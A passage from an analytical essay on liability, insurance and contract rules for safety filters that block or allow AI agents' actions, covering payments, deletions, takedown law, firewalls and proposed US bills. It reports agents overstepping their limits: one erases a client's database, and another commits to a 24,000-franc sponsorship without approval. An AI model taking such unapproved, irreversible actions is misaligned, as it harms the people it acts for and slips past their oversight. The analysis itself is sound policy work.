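By contrast, the cap in the retailer's contract with its filter vendor leaves most of a fraud loss with the retailer, so the retailer keeps its blocking threshold close to the right level. If the vendor refunded every fraud loss, the retailer would have no financial reason to let the filter block anything. A vendor that promises refunds should therefore pay them only if the customer keeps blocking turned on.

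The shares *a* and *b* include lost customers and wasted staff time as well as legal liability. A vendor that is immune from claims over blocks would still not block everything, because its customers would leave. Under the usual terms, a vendor also owes little when its filter wrongly approves a fraudulent invoice, so customers' complaints probably influence its threshold more than the law does. Customers have far more occasions to complain about wrongly blocked actions than wrongly allowed ones, because good actions greatly outnumber harmful ones.

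Many filters can also hold an action for a person to review. If a review costs $25 and the reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful payments, holding a payment is better than allowing it when *rpH*, the expected loss the review prevents, exceeds $25, provided the review causes no costly delay. Even if the reviewer caught only 13.6%, the rate for the testers in Anthropic's study, it would be worth holding a $400,000 payment with a one in 2,000 chance of being fraudulent. For a $500 payment, the chance of fraud would have to exceed about 37%. Holding every payment will also tire the reviewers.

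### Can a filter make a company easier to sue?

Installing a filter can create a new legal claim, for instance if the retailer relies on the filter and stops asking an employee to approve deletions. The best-known example of a company whose precautions increased its liability is Prodigy, which lost a libel ruling because it moderated posts.

A block also gives people a specific decision to complain about. Someone whose payment goes to a criminal can blame the criminal, but if a filter stops a genuine payment and delays a delivery, the retailer's customer knows whom to sue and has a good contract claim.

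The filter's records can also be damaging. The court in *Patco* could compare the bank's risk scores for the fraudulent transfers with those for its customer's normal payments. Without scoring software, there would have been no scores to compare. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is better off not measuring risks it doesn't intend to act on.

Most deployers would be unwise to go without a filter or records of its decisions. A court can find a company negligent for not having a filter, and that becomes more likely as filters become common. Careful companies can also use records to show that the filter was on, that its rules were sensible, and that the mistake was the vendor's. Without records, a deployer may be unable to shift any of the fault to a supplier.

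#### Improvements after an accident

American law also largely removes a company's worry that improving its filter after a loss would look like an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. If the retailer switches its filter from detect-only mode to blocking the day after the client's database disappears, the client can't present the switch as proof that the old setting was careless. The rule follows an English judgment, *Hart v. Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway* (1869), which rejected the idea that a company was foolish merely because people have since learned better.

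The protection has gaps. If the retailer claims that blocking was technically impossible, the client can use the switch to show that it was feasible. Many federal courts admit a company's internal report on what went wrong, even though they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. State rules vary, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The rule also covers only measures taken after the harm, so it doesn't protect a company deciding whether to install its first filter.

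#### Why detect-only mode is a poor legal defence

Detect-only mode would be an odd choice for a company that was mainly worried about lawsuits, because it creates records that could be used against the company without preventing the harm. Running no filter would avoid creating those records, and blocking would prevent much of the harm.

Detect-only mode protects a deployer from claims over wrongful blocks, but outsiders who lose only money rarely win those claims. The main risk is claims from the deployer's own customers when a block makes it deliver late. A deployer with strict deadlines might therefore have a sound legal reason to leave blocking off for some actions. Such a reason is harder to find for permanent deletions, because they can usually wait an hour.

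Vendors have more to gain from a cautious setting that only monitors, because if the customer chooses when to turn blocking on, the vendor can more easily argue that the customer is responsible for the result. This may partly explain why vendors recommend starting with monitoring, although that is also sensible engineering advice.

### What happens when the law punishes only one kind of mistake?

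American copyright law provides an approximate test of the case where *b* is zero. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that stores users' files, or a search engine that links to infringing pages, can avoid damages by promptly removing the material after a proper complaint. The Act also generally protects the company from claims over material it removes in good faith. A company may therefore have to pay heavy damages if it ignores a valid complaint, but it risks almost nothing by obeying an invalid one. The threshold formula predicts that companies will remove nearly everything that people complain about.

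Google's behaviour largely fits this prediction. *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) examined a sample of 1,800 of the 108 million removal requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, the researchers found 28% of the requests questionable, while Google acted on 97.5% of requests overall. Assuming that overall rate applied to the sample, Google granted about 91% of the questionable requests even if every request it refused was questionable.

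Some of the questionable requests probably targeted material that did infringe copyright. The fuller study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017), found mistakes by both software and human senders. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the requests went mostly to Google, so the figure may not hold for smaller websites. Liability is only part of the explanation. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that automation had increased the number of requests so much that meaningful human review was difficult or impossible. A company in that position might grant doubtful requests simply because checking them costs too much.

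#### Tests with material that was clearly lawful

Some researchers avoided the problem of doubtful cases by complaining about material that was plainly legal. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes several of these tests in a review of the research:

- In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century essay through ten internet providers and then sent false copyright complaints. Seven of the ten removed it, although its copyright had expired long before.
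- Oxford researchers did the same with part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question. An American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.
- In India, Rishabh Dara sent providers increasingly unreasonable complaints. Some removed material that he had not even complained about.

These tests are small, and the Oxford one compared only two companies, but they show that some providers removed lawful material without checking it. The American provider's reply also suggests that a small burden on the person complaining can slow the process.

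Some evidence suggests that error is not widespread. In a study of 9,890 Israeli web addresses, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found that at least 88% of the genuine copyright removal requests concerned clear infringement, and only 5% probably did not. But two-thirds of all the requests were about somebody's reputation, not copyright. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society adds that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in free expression, and that much less is known about unlawful material that companies fail to remove.

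A French government survey came closer to measuring how often blocks are wrong. Of the people who had shared other people's audio or video online, 13% had an upload blocked. Of those, 58% challenged the most recent block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. So about a third of the people whose uploads were blocked got the most recent block reversed. The true error rate could be higher, because some people don't challenge a mistake. In an American survey of 1,296 people, only 34% said they would contest a removal they believed was wrong.

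Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy in an experiment. A creator could pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body, and the platform had to cover the cost if the creator won. Platforms became less inclined to remove everything, more creators took part, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly. The remedy raised *b* above zero, and behaviour changed in the direction the formula predicts. A similar charge for proven wrongful blocks could work for agent filters, but only if the customer can show that the action was legitimate.

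#### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) raised the same concern in the moderation of hate speech and other illegal posts. From January 2018, large social networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. They faced fines of up to €50 million for failing to run a proper system for handling complaints but none for removing lawful posts, and critics predicted mass deletion.

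The networks' own reports for the first half of 2018, however, show that Facebook removed about 21% of the items that people reported under NetzDG, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%, so the networks were not removing everything on request. The figures don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and they leave out posts that a network deleted under its own rules without a NetzDG complaint. One likely reason for the restraint is that a network risked a fine for a systematic failure, not for each post that it wrongly left up. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced NetzDG.

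#### Card payments

The switch to chip cards in the US suggests that liability can make companies adopt a safeguard. In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for most counterfeit-card fraud in American shops. If a customer's card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it, the shop bore the loss instead of the bank. By Visa's count, the number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from about 390,000 to more than three million in three years. A rule that made deployers pay for losses a standard filter would have stopped might similarly lead them to use one.

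Moving fraud losses from one company to another can also increase wrongful blocks. For online purchases, the shop usually pays for fraud, but if the bank confirms the buyer's identity through a system called 3-D Secure, the loss usually moves to the bank. Take a $200 sale on which the shop makes $60 and the bank makes $4. If the shop bears the loss, it risks goods that cost $140 to make $60, so it should refuse the sale only if the chance of fraud exceeds 30%. If the bank bears the loss, it risks $200 to make $4, so it should refuse the sale if the chance exceeds 2%.

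The consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in 2015 that American banks wrongly declined about $118 billion of card purchases a year, compared with about $9 billion of actual card fraud. That comparison exaggerates the harm, since many shoppers used another card. It also doesn't separate mistakes caused by the liability rules from those caused by poor software.

The UK's refund rule for payment scams had a similar effect to the chip-card change. When banks became liable for more of the losses, they strengthened their controls and slowed some payments. In each of these examples, greater liability for harm led companies to do more screening or blocking. Liability discourages blocking when companies are liable for the block itself, but current law seldom makes a filter vendor pay for blocking an action.

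### Why do companies leave security tools in detect-only mode?

The best comparison for an agent filter is a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and can block attacks or only report them. According to ImmuniWeb's *Why WAFs are Going Wrong* (2019), a Ponemon Institute survey found that 43% of organisations used these firewalls only to generate alerts. The survey also found that attacks had got past the firewall at 86% of organisations, and ImmuniWeb, itself a security company, suggests that alert-only use contributed to this.

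A later survey, *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security* (Grady and DeMattia, 2021), covered 500 organisations in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. In response to false positives, the equivalent of wrongful blocks, 53% had moved tools to a mode that only logs or monitors, 12% had turned tools off, and 26% had done both, a total of 91%.

The reasons they report are practical. The average organisation received 53 alerts a day and judged 45% of them to be false. Nearly half (46%) said that false positives had taken applications offline for a few days or more, and the same share said this of successful attacks. Three-quarters spent at least as much time on false positives as on real attacks. Nine in ten said they would prefer to run their tools in blocking mode if the problem of false positives were solved. A company that left blocking off mainly because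 of lawsuits would have less reason to give that answer, although fewer false positives would also give fewer people a reason to sue.

Fastly, which sells web firewalls, paid for the survey, and the results support its sales pitch that older tools block too much, so the figures may overstate the problem. *BlackWatch* (2019), a paper on detecting attacks, gives the same explanation, repeating an earlier observation that organisations switch firewalls to detect-only mode to keep false positives from affecting users.

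The same paper describes how rules can produce safeguards that do little. Some organisations install a web firewall only to comply with the card industry's security standard, and never configure or manage it properly. The standard has long accepted a firewall that either blocks attacks or raises alerts that somebody investigates immediately. A company can satisfy an auditor with the alert option and then fail to investigate. If regulators or insurers required agent filters without specifying what the filters must do, deployers could do the same.

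These surveys concern websites, and a filter's mistakes may do less harm or more when it controls an AI agent. An agent can often try another route after a block, which makes a mistaken block less harmful than turning away a paying visitor. But an agent can also make a $400,000 payment, which few website visitors can do. Companies that sell agent filters have made different choices under similar American law. Anthropic made a blocking filter the default for its coding agent, while CrowdStrike tells customers to monitor first. The difference probably has more to do with their products than with liability, since a programmer can immediately correct a mistaken block and an office worker may not know how.

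To separate fear of liability from other motives, a researcher could ask deployers who made the decision and why, and compare blocking rates before and after a change in liability. The answers would need careful interpretation because the motives overlap. For example, a finance director who says that blocked payments "cause trouble with suppliers" may be thinking of late fees, angry phone calls or a lawsuit.

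### Does insurance encourage blocking?

Insurance on its own can give a company less reason to use a filter. Suppose the retailer buys a policy that covers fraud losses above a deductible (the part the customer pays) of $50,000. It then pays 12.5% of a $400,000 loss but all of the $20,000 cost of a wrongful block, so its threshold for blocking rises from 4.8% to about 29%. Because the insurer pays the rest of the fraud loss, it has a stronger reason than most to care whether a filter is on. If it agrees to cover the agent, it can require the retailer to use a filter or charge less if the retailer does.

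#### The exclusions of 2026

Many older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes even though the insurer didn't charge for that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that insurers have largely not priced their exposure to agents, while exclusions are growing. It also warns that many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause claims from all those businesses at once.

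Much of the recent change comes from ISO, the unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures people or damages their property. One removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes only personal and advertising injury cover. The third applies to harm from a business's products and finished work.

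In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion for three other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI and over a customer's AI policies and procedures.

The effect on a deployer depends on the kind of loss:

| Loss | Policy most likely to apply | Effect of an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
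| Care-home resident whose call for help the filter blocked | General liability | ISO's broadest wording could remove cover |
| Supplier whom the filter wrongly called a fraudster | General liability | Two of the ISO exclusions could remove cover |
| Client's deleted database | Errors and omissions | Berkley's wording would probably remove cover |
| Retailer's payment to a fraudster | Crime or cyber insurance | Neither set of exclusions applies directly |

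For the database, the general liability exclusions change little, because standard American policies already state that electronic data is not tangible property.

The words "arising out of" will probably cause disputes, as Lyons (2026) expects in *Arising Out of AI?*. American courts often read the phrase broadly, requiring only a loose causal connection. Suppose the care home's agent wrote a good message to the ambulance service, and a filter with fixed rules blocked it because it contained health data. The care home could argue that the injury arose out of ordinary software. That argument would fail if the filter ran on a language model. A deployer's cover for a wrongful block could therefore depend on the kind of filter it bought.

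By July 2026, it was unclear how many insurers would use the ISO wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve it, but that some might prefer to cover AI for a higher price. Customers may not notice the change. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and that many have lost cover for AI. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price these risks, so she has a financial interest in this gap in cover, but a customer can check whether it has lost cover by reading its renewal documents.

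#### Cyber policies and new cover for agents

Insurers designed much of cyber insurance around attacks by outsiders, so it may not fit losses such as a database deleted by an agent using permissions its owner gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with such a case, the PocketOS deletion. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. One question is whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

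Some companies now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Reuters lists Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover risks such as a model performing worse than expected. FinTech Global's *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* describes an expanded policy that covers agent failures and liability for model errors. Klaimee, founded in 2026, scores an agent before insuring it and says its insurance applies when the agent acts on its own, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*. That condition could lead to disputes, because it is not obvious who acted if an employee tells an agent to "clean up" a server and the agent deletes too much.

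The parties may also blame one another before any insurer pays. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American company that arranges insurance for agents, expects customers to blame the developer and developers to reply that the customer misconfigured the agent. If a separate vendor supplies the filter, it becomes part of that dispute too.

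Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would give Harbor a direct reason to prevent wrongful allows. But if such a company paid for fraud losses and not for missed deadlines, it would also have a reason to block too much. A customer should ask whether the policy also covers wrongful blocks.

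#### Do insurers require a filter that blocks?

Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, told IT Brew (2025) that insurers would probably want "runtime guardrails", rules that software enforces while the agent works. Noma sells security for agents, so it would benefit if insurers asked for such filters.

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, gives a more concrete answer. One of the company's founders, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and described insurance as another way to give AI companies an incentive to act responsibly. The text of the July 2026 version, which accompanied AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, separates what a company should do from what it may do:

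| Safeguard | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Limit the agent to approved tools and check inputs before a tool runs | Should |
| Limit the rate and value of the agent's transactions | Should |
| Log tool calls and monitor them for violations | Should |
| Have outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | Should |
| Check each action against a policy before it runs | May |
| Require a person to approve sensitive actions | May |
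| Measure an input filter's false positives and false negatives | May |

An inline safety filter that judges every action is therefore optional under AIUC-1. Under the standard's section on filtering model inputs, a company can configure the filter to block or only to warn. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, an April 2026 copy of the standard, marks that whole section as optional.

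The simpler safeguards may be a better choice for some losses. A transaction limit of $50,000 would have stopped the retailer's $400,000 payment to a fraudster without any judgement about the invoice, and it would have let the genuine $40,000 deposit through. But it would not have stopped eight fraudulent payments of $50,000 each. The standard's treatment of error rates is harder to defend, because it requires regular tests for actions that the agent should not have been able to take but makes measuring false positives optional. An insurer that pays only for harmful actions has little reason to ask about harmless actions that a filter blocks.

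According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices insurance against it, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, so it could profit from certifying more agents even if claims were high. The insurer has the opposite interest and can withdraw if the standard fails to predict losses.

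Insurers can tighten their requirements quickly. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity as well as a password, and some enforced the requirement. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely when it used it only for its firewall, and the company agreed to give up the policy. Similarly, if the retailer told an insurer that its filter blocked suspicious payments while the filter was still in detect-only mode, it could lose its cover when one of those payments got through.

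## What rules have been proposed for these losses?

Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways to divide the losses that AI agents cause. Most of the proposals deal with harmful actions, so they would do more for the client whose database the agent deleted than for the retailer whose payment the filter blocked. These are the likely results, assuming that the retailer still owes the client $700,000 under their contract:

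| Proposed rule | Allowed deletion | Blocked payment |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the model provider | Client can also collect from the provider | Retailer bears its lost profit |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Retailer pays, as it already must | Retailer bears its lost profit |
| Negligence, with required confirmations and logs | Whoever left out or switched off the confirmation step shares the loss | Retailer bears its lost profit, unless nobody asked it to confirm the payment |
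| Responsibility for whoever can best control the risk | Depends on the cause, such as a missing backup or a faulty update | Vendor pays for its software's mistake, retailer for its own rule |
| Safe harbour | Client can't sue a protected company | Retailer bears its lost profit if the vendor met the conditions |

### Strict liability

In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck argued that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI, because such systems fit poorly into the law on people who act for others (cited in Yao, *Acting with AI*, 2026). If the model provider were strictly liable for whatever its model did, the client could collect its $700,000 without proving that anybody was careless.

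The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. Bexis (2025), a product liability blogger, counts four kinds of claim in it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. The bill has no separate claim for a manufacturing defect. That could hurt a client harmed by a single random error, whose best argument is that the error resembles a manufacturing defect, like the one bottle in a million that explodes.

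Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, deployers could be liable for misusing an AI system or modifying it without permission. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), they could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier.

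Another version puts strict liability on the deployer. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade through blockchains, calls this "sponsor liability" and makes whoever creates or operates an agent pay for all the harm it does. The retailer already owes its client the money, so the rule would mainly help people who have no contract with the deployer, such as those who had made reservations with PocketOS's customers.

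The same proposal recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually moving to insurance and to collateral that agents post in cryptocurrency. Collateral of $60,000 would cover less than 9% of the client's loss. The proposal concedes that liable sponsors would control their agents so tightly that the agents could do less. But tighter control is hardly a drawback when it means buying a $5,000 backup. The objection is stronger if the model provider pays, because the provider doesn't know which customers hold the only copy of somebody's data. Supporters of provider liability can reply that the provider could charge more for agents with permission to delete files, or require customers who use them to keep backups.

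Strict liability for harmful actions does not compensate the retailer for its blocked payment. It could even make such blocks more common, because the liable company would have a reason to block more.

### Confirmation before high-risk actions

Yao, a researcher at Stanford, would keep negligence as the main test but define what a careful developer has to build. An agent would have to describe its plan and get confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders. It would also have to show how uncertain its advice is, periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal any tampering. Judges could check for these features in the agent's code, screens and records, which is easier than deciding whether a model's output was reasonable.

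One of Yao's examples is a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would have a court put four questions to the agent's log:

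- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful action?
- Was the action within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

The sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but he never approved it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The contractor's customer chooses the result but not the method, and generally isn't liable for how the work is done. The company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step could therefore be liable. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent authority to spend. If the agent had replaced his goal with one of its own, Yao would make the developer strictly liable.

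The allowed deletion fits this scheme fairly well. The retailer asked the agent to delete old files, and the agent permanently erased an outsider's data without asking anyone. The agent's developer would be at fault if the product had no confirmation step, and the retailer would be at fault if it had switched that step off. Yao treats letting an agent run on its own as a waiver, which can increase the user's share of the fault if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But a blanket waiver wouldn't excuse the developer for every legally consequential act. If the filter vendor controlled the logs and had deleted them, the court could presume that they would have counted against the vendor, or make the vendor prove that its filter had worked.

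The comparison with a contractor is open to dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an agent as the deployer's instrument, because a deployer that can configure, restrict and stop the agent probably has enough control over it. This reasoning is more convincing for the retailer, which set the agent's permissions, than for Heyneman, who only gave it a task.

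Confirmation also works badly if people stop reading the requests. Yao acknowledges this problem, and the testers in Anthropic's study often did stop reading them. Yao proposes asking only about high-risk actions, adding safeguards such as spending caps and previews, and testing the idea in experiments. If the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 deletions a year, an employee would have to confirm about four each working day, which seems manageable.

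Under this standard, a $40,000 deposit would probably need confirmation anyway, so the retailer couldn't complain that the filter held the payment, but it could complain if the filter didn't ask anyone to confirm it. The retailer's case depends on how soon confirmation must be requested and the payment released, and Yao sets no time limit for either.

### Responsibility for whoever controls the risk

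*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts with a different dispute, in which a user authorises an agent to act inside an online account and the platform refuses to deal with it. If the platform has the final say, it can exploit investments that others have already made. Suppose a company could save $180,000 by spending $100,000 to adapt a purchasing agent to a marketplace. Once the agent was ready, the marketplace could threaten to block it unless the company handed over half the savings. The company would keep only $90,000, less than it spent, so if it expects this threat, it won't adapt the agent. If users have the final say, agent providers spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.

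Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. An agent that meets published standards for authorisation, logging, data use and security would get access, and the platform couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still exclude agents that fail. Their mathematical model supports this compromise, but its simulations illustrate the argument and don't estimate real effects. The model also doesn't produce a single liability rule. Zhang and Xu suggest making each party responsible for the risks it is best placed to prevent, monitor or control:

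- the agent provider for actions outside the agent's authority, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance;
- the platform for arbitrary refusals and for failing to give logged reasons;
- the account holder for malicious instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings;
- the certifier for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews.

The list doesn't include filter vendors, so a vendor's liability would depend on which listed party a court compared it to. A court that treated the vendor like a certifier would hold it liable mainly for gross negligence, while one that treated it like an agent provider would hold it liable for any unsafe automation under its control. The vendor is more like an agent provider, because its filter checks every action, whereas a certifier reviews a product only occasionally.

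For the allowed deletion, the result depends on what went wrong. Only the retailer could have kept a separate backup, and only the vendor could have tested a faulty update. If neither did, each will argue that the other could have prevented the loss at lower cost, and the court will again have to divide responsibility by percentage. Zhang and Xu propose logs, insurance, bonds and fast dispute resolution to make responsibility easier to trace. Those measures would help establish the facts, but a court would still have to decide whose precaution mattered more.

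An honest mistake by the retailer's own filter isn't an arbitrary refusal. But suppose the furniture maker sold through a marketplace that wanted buyers to use its own assistant. If the marketplace rejected the retailer's certified agent for that reason, without explanation, it would be responsible for the missed deal. If the marketplace instead had a genuine security concern, the agent's provider would get notice, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal.

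The June discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a platform with more than 50 million American customers to give reasons when it refuses a consumer's agent on security or privacy grounds. The agent's provider would then have 14 days, a provisional figure, to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out during that time, which makes the process far too slow for a payment due the same day. The provider could also appeal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

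The bill also doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office (2026), the FTC would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

### Safe harbours

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would make some AI developers immune from civil lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill covers errors by AI that licensed professionals use to provide their services. It wouldn't protect the model provider in the example where the filter allowed the deletion, because a retailer's purchasing staff aren't licensed professionals. If an accountant's agent erased a client's tax records, the provider might be immune, which would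 leave the client to rely on its claim against the accountant.

Certification can offer weaker protection. Under the AI AGENT Act draft, a certificate from a recognised independent body creates a presumption that the provider has met its duties, but others can rebut it with evidence. A similar rule for filters would help a certified vendor in court, but the client could still win by proving, for instance, that the vendor skipped its tests before an update.

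A certificate describes the product the certifier tested, but an update can sharply change a filter's error rates. Zhang and Xu propose updating standards at regular intervals and after serious failures. It would be simpler to suspend a filter's certificate after any update that noticeably worsens its results on a fixed test.

A safe harbour for good-faith blocks, like the one Australia gives companies that disrupt suspected scams, would protect a vendor that held the retailer's deposit on reasonable grounds and released it promptly. Vendors already face little liability for these blocks, which weakens the argument that they would otherwise hesitate to stop suspicious payments. The main value of the safe harbour would therefore be the conditions a vendor had to meet to get it.

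### How far have the bills got?

Congress has passed none of these bills:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Create a federal product liability claim | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Give some developers immunity | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Impose a duty of care on developers and deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
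| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Regulate consumers' agents and their access to platforms | Senate Commerce Committee, introduced July 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make it easier for outsiders to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Blackburn's draft. The Hawley–Murphy bill includes both criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The CLAIM Act, described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), could help the client in the case where the filter allowed the deletion, if the act's final text covers lost business data. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care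 for AI companies in a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, that draft could displace California's AB 316.

Any bills that haven't passed by January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing new legislation on company liability. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. However, most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

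The Trump administration favours liability under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. Courts would have to decide how much the developer and the deployer each owe, with few precedents to guide them.

### Contract terms that companies could adopt now

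The retailer and its vendor can settle many of these questions by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their contracts with agent suppliers cover security, logging, incident notification and liability. A filter contract could be much more specific.

A contract could set error rates through an acceptance test, such as a requirement that the filter miss no more than 10% of 200 planted frauds. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would fail that test by chance more than four times in ten, so a vendor would reasonably object. The companies could agree to repeat the test with more cases if the result falls between 10% and 14%, and to treat only a result above 14% as a breach. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would miss more than 14% of the 200 frauds only about 3% of the time.

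Wrongful allows and wrongful blocks should have separate liability caps, so that one fraudulent payment doesn't use up the money available for a wrongly blocked payment. The cap for wrongful allows should state that money paid to a fraudster is a direct loss. The cap for wrongful blocks should expressly include lost profit, which the general exclusions would otherwise bar.

The contract should also name who sets each threshold and who may override the filter. The retailer might set the payment limit, while the vendor sets the risk score at which the filter holds an invoice. Each would be responsible for its own setting and would tell the other about any change. If a retailer's employee releases a held payment after reading the filter's reason for holding it, the retailer would bear the loss.

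Both companies should keep copies of the filter's decision records, including any override, until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. They could also adopt Yao's rule on missing evidence, so that an arbitrator presumes the vendor's software failed if the vendor can't produce its records. A vendor may resist sharing the details of its scoring because a leak would help fraudsters, so an independent expert could examine them instead.

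#### A clause on held payments

A rule on prompt correction, like Australia's, could become a clause with a price. Suppose the vendor has ten minutes to notify a named employee of a held payment, and ten more to release it once the employee confirms it. If the vendor misses either deadline, it pays the retailer's proven loss, including lost profit, up to $200,000 a year. For the $40,000 deposit, which the filter holds at noon and the retailer must pay by five, the clause would work like this:

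| What happens after the filter holds the payment | Standard terms | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at 12:05, but no employee replies | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Employee confirms at 12:20, vendor releases the payment at 6:00 | Almost nothing | $200,000 |
| Vendor sends no notice | Almost nothing | $200,000 |

The vendor pays for slow handling, not for suspecting a genuine payment, so the clause gives it little reason to let more fraud through.

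To estimate the cost, suppose the agent makes 5,000 genuine payments a year and the filter wrongly holds 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its coding agent. The vendor misses a deadline in 2% of those cases, and one in ten of the payments it mishandles was urgent enough to cause a $200,000 claim. The average annual cost is

5,000 × 0.4% × 2% × 10% × $200,000 = $8,000.

The vendor might add $10,000 to its $60,000 fee, and a retailer that could not easily absorb the loss of a deal might accept. But all these figures except the 0.4% are assumptions. If the filter wrongly held 2% of payments, the cost would rise to $40,000, two-thirds of the current fee.

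A vendor might still refuse because one fault could bring claims from every customer at once, which is also its usual objection to higher caps. With 100 similar customers, it screens about 2,000 payments each working day, about 200 of them urgent. If a faulty update held them all and also stopped the notices, every customer could claim its full $200,000, for a total of $20 million against the vendor's annual revenue of $6 million. The vendor might also be unable to check how much profit the retailer lost, or to make another company's platform release the payment. It might also fear that the retailer would leave more payments until the last afternoon.

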